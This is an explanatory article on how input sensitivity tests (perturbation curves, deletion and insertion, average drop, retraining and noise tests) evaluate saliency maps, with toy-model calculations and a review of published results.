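# Input sensitivity tests for saliency maps: perturbation, retraining and noise

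## What an input sensitivity test checks

A saliency map scores each feature of an input by how much it mattered to a machine learning model's output. The features are usually pixels or regions in an image, and words in a text. Each map belongs to one input, one model and one target output, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". People mostly view the scores as a heatmap laid over the image. The algorithm that produces the map is called a saliency method, and *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) points out that two methods can give different maps for the same model and input. An input sensitivity test checks such maps against the model by changing the input and seeing whether the scores fit what happens.

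Looking at the heatmap is a poor substitute for an input sensitivity test. If the heatmap highlights empty background, the method may be faulty, or the model may really depend on the background. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations of AI models, note that people cannot reliably tell these two cases apart. The second case is plausible. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, still made confident predictions with 95% of each image masked. The remaining pixels looked like nonsense to people, so an accurate map of such a network would too.

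### The saliency methods

Suppose f is the target output and x_i is the value of feature i. The simplest method, the gradient, uses the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i, often as an absolute value. The derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes by a tiny amount. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, giving x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

The gradient and gradient times input can rank features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example in which capital in ten years equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher, which is the right ranking for deciding where to put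 the next dollar. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so the first ranks higher, which is right for explaining where the final capital came from. A test that removes whole features bears on where the output came from, a question the plain gradient doesn't answer.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, needs a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, such as an all-black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. A feature equal to its baseline value therefore always scores zero, however the model uses it. Angie Boggust, co-lead author of *Saliency Cards*, explains in MIT News'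 *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models* that a black baseline makes every black pixel appear unimportant, although black in an X-ray can mean something to a clinician.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the output. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the shares that reach the input are the scores. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of LRP gives the same map as gradient times input when the network's only nonlinearity is the ReLU, a function that passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. So if both methods do well in a comparison on such a network, their results count as one.

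Guided backpropagation also starts from the gradient, but counts only the paths through the network along which the gradients are positive. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. It takes the grids of activations in one internal layer, usually the last convolutional one, weights them by their gradients, keeps the positive part and stretches the coarse result to the size of the image. Chattopadhay and colleagues published a variant, Grad-CAM++, in 2018. SmoothGrad is used with another method, averaging the maps that method produces for many noisy copies of the input.

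RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, needs no access to the model's internals. It covers the input with many random masks, runs the model on each masked version and adds up the masks, each weighted by the model's confidence on that version. Because RISE and SmoothGrad use random numbers, two runs on an unchanged input can give somewhat different maps, so when a test compares two maps, the difference may come partly from this randomness.

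### Input, label and model sensitivity

All such tests are meant to measure faithfulness, the older term for how accurately a map reflects the way the model reached its output. Faithfulness is hard to test because a method can pass one test and fail another. Boggust and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations of those methods, and concluded that faithfulness is too broad a goal. They split it into sensitivity to the input, the label and the model.

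Input sensitivity here means whether a saliency method accurately reflects the model's own sensitivity to transformations of the input. If a change to the input meaningfully affects the output, as in an adversarial attack (a small alteration designed to produce a wrong answer), the method should assign importance to the features that changed. If the output stays the same, as it often does when a little random noise is added, the method should give those features no additional importance. In fairness testing, for example, changing a person's race or age in the input may change a model's decision. If the saliency map still scores that feature as unimportant, someone may trust and deploy a discriminatory model.

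A label sensitivity test keeps the input and the model fixed and changes the target output. For example, a biologist whose model predicts how well one antibody binds to several molecules wants to know which parts of the antibody matter for each molecule, and a method that returns nearly the same map for every molecule can't show this. A model sensitivity test keeps the input and the target fixed and changes the model, most often by replacing some of its learned weights with random numbers. The map should change here too. Of the 33 evaluations, fifteen concern input sensitivity, eight model sensitivity and two label sensitivity, and the other eight concern how people perceive a map.

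If a method's saliency maps lose their structure when the researcher scrambles the model's weights, the maps depend on the model, but they may still rank the features of a given input incorrectly.

### Three questions, and what each one measures

Boggust and colleagues cite fourteen works that test input sensitivity. The field has grown much larger than this. Dembinsky and colleagues count 362 publications that introduce or use evaluation metrics, and sort the metrics into 41 groups, though their count covers explanations of every type, not only saliency maps. The fourteen works can be grouped under three questions.

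An input sensitivity test checks whether a model's output changes when the salient features change and stays the same when the others do. The tester computes a saliency map, alters the features it ranks high or low, and records the model's output. Samek, Binder and colleagues did this with regions of images in 2017. Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero one at a time, starting from the highest score or from the lowest. Researchers who propose a new method often use such a test to compare it with older ones, as the RISE and Grad-CAM++ papers do, and as Jung and Oh did in 2021 for another relative of Grad-CAM. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère studied the metrics themselves in 2022. In all of these tests, an image with pixels missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

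A retraining test checks whether the salient features are enough to train a new model that performs as well as the old one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues built the best-known test of this type in 2019. The tester alters every image in a dataset according to its own saliency map, trains a new model on the altered images and measures the new model's accuracy.

The survey also cites *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) under retraining, but this appears to be a mistake because the paper involves no retraining. It tests output by searching for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of features that keeps the original model's output above a chosen threshold with everything else masked. The group used retraining in its next paper, on overinterpretation, where new classifiers trained on only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image lost little accuracy.

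In the same paper, one network classified the 5% pixel subsets chosen for it with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network of the same architecture reached 25.8% on the same subsets. So pixels that suffice for one model need not suffice for another with the same architecture, even though a model trained on such pixels from the start can do well with them. A retraining test therefore measures how well some model can learn from the kept pixels, whereas input sensitivity is defined for the model that the map was supposed to explain. Boggust and colleagues call the retraining tests extensions of the output tests, which seems fair as long as readers don't treat the results as interchangeable.

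An input sensitivity test can check whether a saliency map responds properly to noise, or to a transformation that carries no information. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) added small amounts of noise to the input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) applied an uninformative transformation to a whole dataset. In each case the tester runs the saliency method before and after the change and compares the two maps.

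Only noise tests measure change in the map. In an output test, the tester computes the map once, uses it to choose which features to alter, and measures the model's output. In a retraining test, the maps again determine what to alter, but the tester measures the accuracy of a new model. Good results on one type of test are therefore little evidence of good results on the others. For example, a method that returned the same wrong map for every input would be perfectly stable under noise.

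The table lists all fourteen works. Boggust and colleagues name works only for the retraining and map questions, so the table puts the other nine under output by elimination, and some fit only loosely. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's second paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), tests both faithfulness and stability, and the stability test concerns the map. The "input consistency" test that Ding and Koehn applied to language models in 2021 probably also belongs under the map question.

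| Work | Question in the survey | What the test alters | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | Output | Image regions, in order of saliency | The model's output |
| Ancona and colleagues | Output | Pixels set to zero, highest or lowest score first | The target output |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | Output | Pixels deleted or inserted in order of saliency | The model's output |
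| Chattopadhay and colleagues | Output | Less salient parts of the image, dimmed | The model's confidence |
| Jung and Oh | Output | Salient or other parts of the image, masked | The model's confidence |
| Gomez and colleagues | Output | Pixels masked or revealed in order of saliency | The model's output |
| Sundararajan and colleagues | Output | The whole input, replaced by the baseline | The output change, against the sum of the scores |
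| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* | Output (one test concerns the map) | Features removed; separately, small changes to the input | Output change against score; separately, change in the map |
| Ding and Koehn | Output (probably nearer to map) | Text, replaced by similar text | Consistency of the maps |
| Carter and colleagues, *What made you do this?* | Retraining (in fact output) | Everything outside a small subset, masked | The original model's output, against a threshold |
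| Hooker and colleagues | Retraining | Salient pixels, removed from the whole dataset | A new model's accuracy |
| Kindermans and colleagues | Map | The whole dataset, by an uninformative transformation | Change in the map |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, *Robustness of Interpretability Methods* | Map | The input, by small noise | Change in the map |
| Yeh and colleagues | Map (one test concerns output) | The input, by small noise or other perturbations | Change in the map; separately, predicted against actual output change |

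### A model small enough to check by hand

With a real network nobody has the right answer to compare a map with. A toy model gets around this. Let there be four features and let

f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄

with the input x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and a baseline value of zero for every feature. The output is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7, and at the baseline it is 0.

Map A gives features x₁ to x₄ the scores (4, 2, 1, 0). It is correct in a strict sense, because each score equals the drop in output when that feature is set to zero. The scores also hold for groups because the terms add, so removing x₁ and x₃ together lowers the output by 5. Any sensible method ought to find this map. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP all give the same scores on a linear model. The plain gradient gives them here too, because every feature equals 1.

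Map B, with scores (1, 4, 2, 0), is wrong. It ranks x₂ first, x₃ second and x₁ third, even though x₁ supplies more than half of the output. Its score for x₄ is correct. B has the same four numbers as A in a different order, so nothing about B alone, including its total and the spread of its scores, reveals the mistake. A test has to change the input to find it.

The toy example also shows how the kinds of sensitivity differ. Setting x₁ to zero changes the input, so it concerns input sensitivity. Replacing the coefficient 4 with another number would change the model, and checking whether the map changed with it would test model sensitivity. Testing label sensitivity would require a second output.

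The toy example leaves out interactions between features. Ancona and colleagues show that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they study can produce scores that add up to the output change for every possible group of removed features, because one number per feature can't record how features interact. Take f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), again with a baseline of zero. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing both. Matching the single removals therefore requires scores of 1 and 1, but matching the joint removal requires scores that add up to 1, such as ½ and ½.

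## Removing features in order of saliency

Many of the tests that measure a model's output remove features in order of saliency. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, publishes an online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, and its entry on these tests cites more than 70 works. The tests follow roughly the same procedure, though the details vary.

1. Rank. Compute the saliency map for one input and sort the features by score. With images, the features may be single pixels or small squares of pixels.
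2. Remove. Replace the highest-ranked feature, or the highest-ranked batch, with a baseline value.
3. Re-score. Run the same model on the altered input and record the target output. Then go back to step 2 and remove the next feature as well, until a chosen fraction of the input has gone.
4. Average. Do this for many inputs and average the outputs at each step. Plotted against the fraction removed, the averages form the perturbation curve.
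5. Summarise. Reduce the curve to one number, usually an area, and compare it with the number for another saliency method and for a random ranking.

The ranking stays fixed throughout, even though removing one feature may change how the model uses the others.

### Pixel flipping and region perturbation

The test began as pixel flipping. Bach, Binder and colleagues used it in 2015, in the paper that introduced LRP, on images whose pixels had only two possible values. Removing a pixel meant switching it to the other value. A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite to switch to, and one pixel among tens of thousands usually matters very little. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore generalised the test to small regions and to any way of destroying the information in them. (The journal version appeared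 in 2017.)

They also named the two orders of removal. Most relevant first, or MoRF, starts with the highest-scoring region, and least relevant first, or LeRF, starts with the lowest. Write MoRF(k) for the model's output after k removals in the first order and LeRF(k) for its output after k removals in the second. For a run of L steps, the area over the perturbation curve is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − MoRF(k)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

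and the tester averages it over all the images. AOPC is the mean fall in output during the run, so it is high when the output falls early. The area between the perturbation curves uses both orders:

ABPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [LeRF(k) − MoRF(k)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

A map gets a high ABPC if the output collapses when its top regions go and holds up when its bottom regions go.

The toy model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄ shows the arithmetic. The correct map A ranks the features x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, and the wrong map B ranks them x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄. Setting features to zero one at a time gives these outputs:

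| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, MoRF | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map A, LeRF | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Map B, MoRF | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B, LeRF | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Under MoRF, A's falls from the starting output are 0, 4, 6, 7 and 7, so its AOPC is 24/5 = 4.8. B's falls are 0, 2, 3, 7 and 7, so its AOPC is 19/5 = 3.8. The ABPC is 2.6 for A and 0.6 for B.

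The lowest possible AOPC in this example is 2.2, not zero, and the average over all 24 possible orders of the four features is 3.5. Map A, at 4.8, is therefore 1.3 better than a random ranking, while map B, at 3.8, is only 0.3 better. A random ranking is the simplest control map, and an AOPC is hard to interpret without one.

According to DFKI's catalogue, Šimić and colleagues (2022) use a check that needs no control, which is whether removing the top features always leaves a lower output than removing the bottom ones. Map A passes at every step, but Map B fails at the second, where removing its top two features leaves an output of 4 and removing its bottom two leaves 3.

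Papers also define the area slightly differently. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) leaves out the k = 0 term and divides by the number of steps. With that formula, A would score 6 and B 4.75 from the same outputs. The paper also reports normalised versions of both areas, because different scans can have different score ranges.

### Samek's experiment

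Samek and colleagues compared LRP with the gradient and with deconvolution, which sends a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive part at each ReLU. They used two networks trained by other researchers and 5,040 images from each of three datasets. ILSVRC2012, part of ImageNet, consists mostly of photographs of objects, while MIT Places and SUN397 consist of scenes. The target output was always the network's predicted class, so the test needed no labels.

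They divided each image into squares of 9×9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and replaced every pixel in a square with a random value from a uniform distribution. Each run replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, or 15.7% of the image, and they repeated it ten times to even out the randomness. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. Stopping at 15.7% saved computing time, but they also chose to stop there because, when comparing methods, they cared about the most relevant regions and not about how a map ranked the irrelevant ones.

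LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random ranking, and the gradient came last. On SUN397 the gradient maps scored below the random ranking, meaning that choosing squares at random lowered the prediction score more than choosing them by gradient.

The same network gave a different result on MIT Places, where the gradient maps started out clearly better than random. Samek and colleagues point out that the network was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 photographs were out-of-distribution inputs even with nothing removed. They suggest that training had not properly shaped the output in that area of the input space, and the gradient describes how the output varies locally. They also note that the gradient concerns very particular small changes, not the replacement of whole regions, but this applies to both datasets and so can't explain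 the difference between them.

LRP's win deserves some caution because much the same group invented both LRP and the test. They argue that the test gives LRP no artificial advantage, since it assumes only that a good map ranks regions by their relevance to the classification, not that relevance should add up as it does in LRP. They also say that LRP suits two-class networks better than the many-class networks they used. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the comparison included only two other methods and predates integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE.

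The scores also depend on the images and the model. The methods beat the random ranking by a much larger margin on ILSVRC2012 than on the scenes, probably because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so even a random square is likely to include some. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Samek and colleagues found that one network's AOPC rose with its accuracy during training. Comparisons of two saliency methods by AOPC should therefore use the same model and images for both.

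### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two versions that are now most familiar for images. Its deletion test, which is close to MoRF, sets pixels to a constant value in batches, most salient first, and records the class probability until no original pixels remain. The score is the area under the curve instead of over it, so lower is better. Its insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good map should raise the probability quickly, so a larger area is better.

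Dividing the toy model's outputs by 7 scales them to between 0 and 1. Each curve plots the scaled outputs against the fraction of features removed or inserted, with straight lines joining the points. Map A's deletion curve is 1, 3/7, 1/7, 0, 0, and the area under it is 0.268. Map B's area is 0.446. If the insertion test starts from all zeros, A's outputs before the division are 0, 4, 6, 7, 7 and B's are 0, 2, 3, 7, 7, so the areas are 0.732 and 0.554. A random ranking averages 0.5 on both tests.

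The areas under each map's deletion and insertion curves add up to 1. In an additive model, a feature contributes the same amount whatever else is present, so removing the top k features from the full input lowers the output by as much as adding them to the baseline raises it. The insertion curve is therefore the deletion curve turned upside down, and either score can be calculated from the other. ABPC provides no further information, since in this model it is always 7 less than twice the AOPC.

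A separate equivalence holds for every model. Restoring features to a blank input from highest-ranked to lowest produces the same inputs as removing them from lowest-ranked to highest, in reverse order. Insertion is therefore LeRF run backwards, as the DFKI catalogue notes, and *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) limits its experiments to MoRF and LeRF because the scores can be converted. The conversion requires both tests to use the same baseline value. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted features with a constant but inserted features into a blurred image, so their insertion scores don't match those from running their deletion test in LeRF order.

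Monotonicity is a weaker insertion test. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes it as adding features from the least important to the most important and checking that the model's performance keeps improving. In the toy model, map A gives 0, 0, 1, 3, 7 and map B gives 0, 0, 4, 5, 7. Neither sequence falls, so the wrong map does as well as the right one. Any order would pass, because no feature in this model has a negative effect.

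### What redundancy does to the two tests

Real models are rarely additive. Suppose a photograph shows two similar dogs, and either one is enough for the model to classify it as "dog". A simple example is f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), the larger of the two values, with input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero. Removing one feature leaves the output at 1, and removing the second lowers it to 0, so the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0. The insertion curve is 0, 1, 1. Each curve has an area of 0.75, so the areas sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

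Now add a third feature, x₃, that stands for the background and has no effect on the output. Three rankings get the following scores:

| Ranking, most important first | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.833 | 0.500 |

The second ranking puts one dog first, then the background, then the other dog. The insertion score doesn't reflect this mistake, because one dog is already enough for the full output, but the deletion score does. The third ranking is even worse because it puts the background first. Its deletion score is the same as the second ranking's, and only insertion separates them. Both tests are therefore needed to tell the three rankings apart.

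For the product f(x) = x₁x₂, which is 0 unless both features are present, the areas are misleading in the other direction. The deletion and insertion areas are both 0.25, which looks excellent for deletion and terrible for insertion, although both possible rankings are equally good and no map could do better. A deletion or insertion score therefore depends partly on how the model combines its features.

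### Results with deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues compared their own method, RISE, with Grad-CAM, LIME and a sliding window on the ImageNet validation images. The sliding window covers one part of the image at a time, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for randomly altered copies of the image. RISE had the best deletion and insertion scores on both networks. On ResNet50 it scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE builds its maps by masking the image, which is very close to what the tests do, so its success is less surprising than a gradient method's would be.

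Petsiuk and colleagues also report better scores for ResNet50 than for VGG16, an older network, and consider this natural because ResNet50 is the better classifier. Their figures support this for insertion but not for deletion, where all four methods have lower, and so better, scores on VGG16 (0.098 for RISE). This is probably because the scores use the raw probability. If a network is less confident about the intact image, its curve starts lower and has less area under it, regardless of the saliency map. Dividing each curve by its starting value, as in the toy example, would remove this effect.

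The two tests can also rank saliency methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) proposed a method that scores each image patch by the statistical dependence between masking the patch and the model's output. On 1,000 ImageNet images and ResNet50, the more accurate of its two versions beat RISE on deletion (0.105 against 0.114) but lost on insertion (0.481 against 0.554).

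They suggest that the shape of the maps is responsible. A sharp map picks out a small, decisive area, so the output drops quickly when the tester deletes it. Insertion starts with an empty image, and a more spread-out map adds useful secondary information early. RISE's maps are much more spread out than theirs, but the two methods differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't establish the explanation. They therefore also varied the sharpness of their own maps. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, going from a 6×6 grid of patches to a 10×10 grid improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 and worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340, averaged over 27 runs. Both changes fit the explanation, though the change in deletion is small.

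Novello and colleagues prefer deletion to insertion if they have to choose. They argue that most of the deletion score comes from the first few removals, when the image still resembles the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline image that may distort the result. The baseline seems to matter a lot. RISE's insertion score for ResNet50 was 0.727 in the original RISE paper, where the starting image was blurred, and 0.554 in Novello and colleagues' paper, where it was black. The two experiments differed in other details, but Petsiuk and colleagues had already found that starting from a blurred image raises the insertion scores of every method. Absolute scores from different papers are not comparable unless the baselines match.

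However, deletion alone couldn't distinguish between a map that ranked one dog's pixels first and a map that ranked the background first in the redundancy example. If the map is meant to show what is enough for the prediction, insertion is the more relevant test.

### Average drop and increase in confidence

All the tests above use only the order of the scores. Average drop also uses their sizes. Chattopadhay and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM++*, multiply the image by its own saliency map, pixel by pixel. With the map scaled to run from 0 to 1, the most salient parts keep their brightness and the rest goes dark. If Y is the model's confidence in the class for the full image and O is its confidence for the dimmed image, then

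average drop = mean of max(0, Y − O) / Y over all images, as a percentage

A lower average drop is better. Dimming the rest of the image sometimes raises the model's confidence, perhaps because it hides something distracting, and average drop counts these cases as a drop of zero. A second score, increase in confidence, is the percentage of images for which this happens, and higher is better.

On the ImageNet validation set, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.84%, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller set of object photographs, the average drops were 19.53% and 28.54%. Chattopadhay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ includes more of what matters for the decision. Jung and Oh used the same two scores. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, still lists them among its standard metrics, along with deletion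 and insertion.

A serious problem with average drop is that it can favor a map with no information over the correct one, as the toy model shows. Scaled to a maximum of 1, map A becomes (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0). Multiplying the input by it gives an output of 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25, a drop of 25%. Map B becomes (0.25, 1, 0.5, 0), which gives 3.5, a drop of 50%. The correct map, A, therefore scores better than B. But a map that gives every feature a score of 1 leaves the input unchanged, so its drop is 0% and it scores better than A. Smaller changes to the scores can also reduce the drop. Taking the square root of each of A's scaled scores keeps the ranking the same but reduces the drop to 15.5%, only because the map is brighter.

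Poppi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, tested a method called Fake-CAM on real networks. Its maps are 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top-left corner. These maps explain nothing, but they had almost ideal results on two scores. The average drop was almost zero because the dimmed image is nearly identical to the original, and the increase in confidence was usually very high because the corner is unlikely to contain the object.

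This makes the advantage of Grad-CAM++ hard to interpret. Its maps may include more of the relevant evidence, as Chattopadhay and colleagues believe, or they may leave more of the image visible, and average drop can't distinguish the two. Deletion and insertion are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare maps at the same number of pixels. Raising every score without changing the order has no effect on them.

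One remedy is to combine average drop with other scores, as in ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of average drop, coherency and complexity. Complexity reflects how much of the image the map highlights, so a map of all ones does very badly on it, and one bad score is enough to make the harmonic mean low. This stops Fake-CAM, but the metric can still be gamed. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that naive maps can score well on average drop and complexity at the same time.

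### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

For text, the features are words or tokens, the pieces of words that a language model works with. The best-known removal tests here come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues published in 2020. It contains language tasks in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. Agreement with those passages doesn't show that the model used them, so the benchmark also includes two tests on the model itself. Call the words that an explanation singles out the rationale. Then

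comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(rationale alone)

where f is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. Comprehensiveness should be high, because taking out the important words ought to hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, which is confusing at first. The number measures what the model loses when it sees only the rationale, so a value near zero means that the rationale is sufficient.

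A saliency map scores every word but doesn't specify which words form the rationale. The tester therefore uses the highest-scoring words as the rationale, repeats the test at several cut-offs, and averages the results, much as in AOPC. Comprehensiveness is then a MoRF test with a few large steps, and sufficiency is the corresponding insertion test.

In the toy model, if the rationale is the single top feature, map A has a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency of 3. Map B has 2 and 5. Because the model is additive, each pair adds up to 7, and the two scores again contain the same information. A film review with both "superb" and "wonderful" may behave more like the two dogs. If either word is enough for a positive prediction, "superb" alone is a sufficient rationale, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because "wonderful" remains, so the low score doesn't mean that the model ignored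 "superb".

The length of a rationale affects its scores, just as the brightness of a map affects average drop. A rationale that contains the entire text has a perfect sufficiency of 0 because the model still sees the full text, and removing that rationale leaves an empty text. Comparisons between saliency methods are therefore fair only when every method may select the same number of words.

### Deletion and insertion on a vision-language model

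Researchers still use these tests on much newer models. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used deletion and insertion to test their fast saliency method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. The method counts only the direct contribution of each part of the image to the words the model generates. They wanted to use the maps as a training signal, rewarding the model when its saliency fell inside regions that people had marked as relevant. They acknowledged that such a simple method might be less faithful than slower ones, so they used the tests to check whether it was faithful enough.

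An answer of several words has no single class probability, so Gong and colleagues measured how the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer to the original image changed as the image was altered. They rescaled this value so that the blank image scores 0 and the original scores 100. They reported the score with 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels deleted or inserted, rather than the area under the curve. The table compares their method with two of its rivals on 1,000 images from COCO Caption, a dataset of photographs with descriptions. ATTN-LRP is a version of LRP for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and TAM is another recent method for vision-language models.

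| Method | Deletion at 5%, 15%, 30% (lower is better) | Insertion at 5%, 15%, 30% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 70.96, 59.45, 50.34 | 0.06, 14.39, 45.22 |
| ATTN-LRP | 76.42, 64.22, 52.92 | −0.06, 12.10, 45.67 |
| TAM | 83.91, 79.33, 73.29 | 0.02, 23.54, 45.24 |

The new method has the best deletion scores at all three points, but the insertion results are mixed. TAM is far ahead on insertion at 15%, despite being about 20 points worse on deletion, and the three methods are practically level at 30%. These results support the claim that the fast method is about as faithful as its rivals, but they don't show that it is better overall. The comparison also has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much of the fall from 100 to about 71 comes from choosing the right 5% of pixels rather than from removing any 5%.

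Reporting scores at three points also shows differences between them that the area under the curve would hide. On OpenPSG, another of the paper's datasets, every method had a negative insertion score at 5%, between −2.71 and −11.77. Showing the model the supposedly most important 5% of the image made its original answer less likely than showing it nothing. All the methods are unlikely to have chosen badly in the same way, so the more likely cause is that a few scattered patches on a blank canvas are an out-of-distribution input. ATTN-LRP had the worst score at 5% and the best at 30%, with 39.66 against 35.87 for the new method, so it would rank last or first if only one of these points were reported.

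## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

Most image classifiers need a number for every pixel, so a removal test can't leave a pixel out. The tester has to put another value there, and the model's output then depends on the new value as well as on the loss of the old one.

### Why no value is neutral

Black is a common choice for images, but black pixels are features too, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a baseline of zero "often pathological" for this reason. Zero can also be wrong for categorical features. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feature whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for four categories. Setting it to 0 moves the case into another category instead of removing the feature.

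A replacement can also make a model predict a wrong class. For example, a model may classify a photograph covered in flat squares as a checkerboard. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) uses the term missingness bias for the errors that blacked-out pixels cause in convolutional networks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which ResNet-50 assigns masked images to plausible but incorrect classes.

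Even a patch that resembles nothing in particular makes the image an out-of-distribution input, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Suppose the toy model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄ never saw a zero in training, and any zero in the input lowers the output by a further 5, though never below 0. Removing features in the order of either the correct map A or the wrong map B now gives outputs of 7, 0, 0, 0, 0. Both maps have an AOPC of 5.6, and a random ranking averages 5.4. Without the penalty, the scores were 4.8 for A, 3.8 for B and 3.5 for a random ranking. The penalty removes the difference between A and B but raises both scores, so someone who saw only the AOPC would think the maps had improved.

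People expect an explanation to show how a model learned to use its features. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that inputs unlike the training data are a problem for this purpose. On such inputs, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designer's settings, because the model had no similar data to learn from. The more common objection is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the input looked strange. They find this objection insufficient because, for one trained model, it is clear that replacing the features changed the prediction.

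One example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove the word, the tester replaces it with the mask token, the model's placeholder for a hidden word. Every test then compares the model's prediction for the word with its output for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data for this task. The drop in output can be measured accurately and still be a poor guide to what the model learned from the words.

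### The options

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared replacements without using saliency maps. They removed patches in random order and plotted the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. The area under this curve is high if the model can still use what remains of the image. The choice of replacement affected the area most, with a typical spread of 0.188, against 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for patch shape.

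Zero is simple to compute and exactly repeatable, but it isn't always black. Image pipelines usually subtract the dataset's average colour before the model receives the image, so a zero inserted after this step is a mid-grey. Black is also a problem when the background is already black, as it is for handwritten digits. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, note that zero may then leave the output unchanged. Suppose a model recognises a 3 partly by the gap that would be closed in an 8. A map that ranks the gap highly is right, but blacking out the gap changes nothing, so the test gives the map no credit.

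Replacing removed pixels with the channel mean (the dataset's average red, green and blue) avoids extreme brightness, but flat grey patches are still unnatural. How much this matters depends on the model. Blücher's group tested two ResNet50 models that were trained differently. The standard one quickly lost confidence as grey patches accumulated. The other, trained with a newer recipe that heavily alters the training images, stayed confident in the right class even when most of the image had been replaced, apparently because it had learned to ignore constant patches.

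Blurring keeps the local colours and avoids hard edges, so the image looks less damaged, but it also removes less information. A blurred patch of sky is still recognisably sky, so if the model relies on colour, the test may not detect that reliance. Blurring is poorly suited to tabular data because it needs neighbouring features, and the order of the columns is usually arbitrary.

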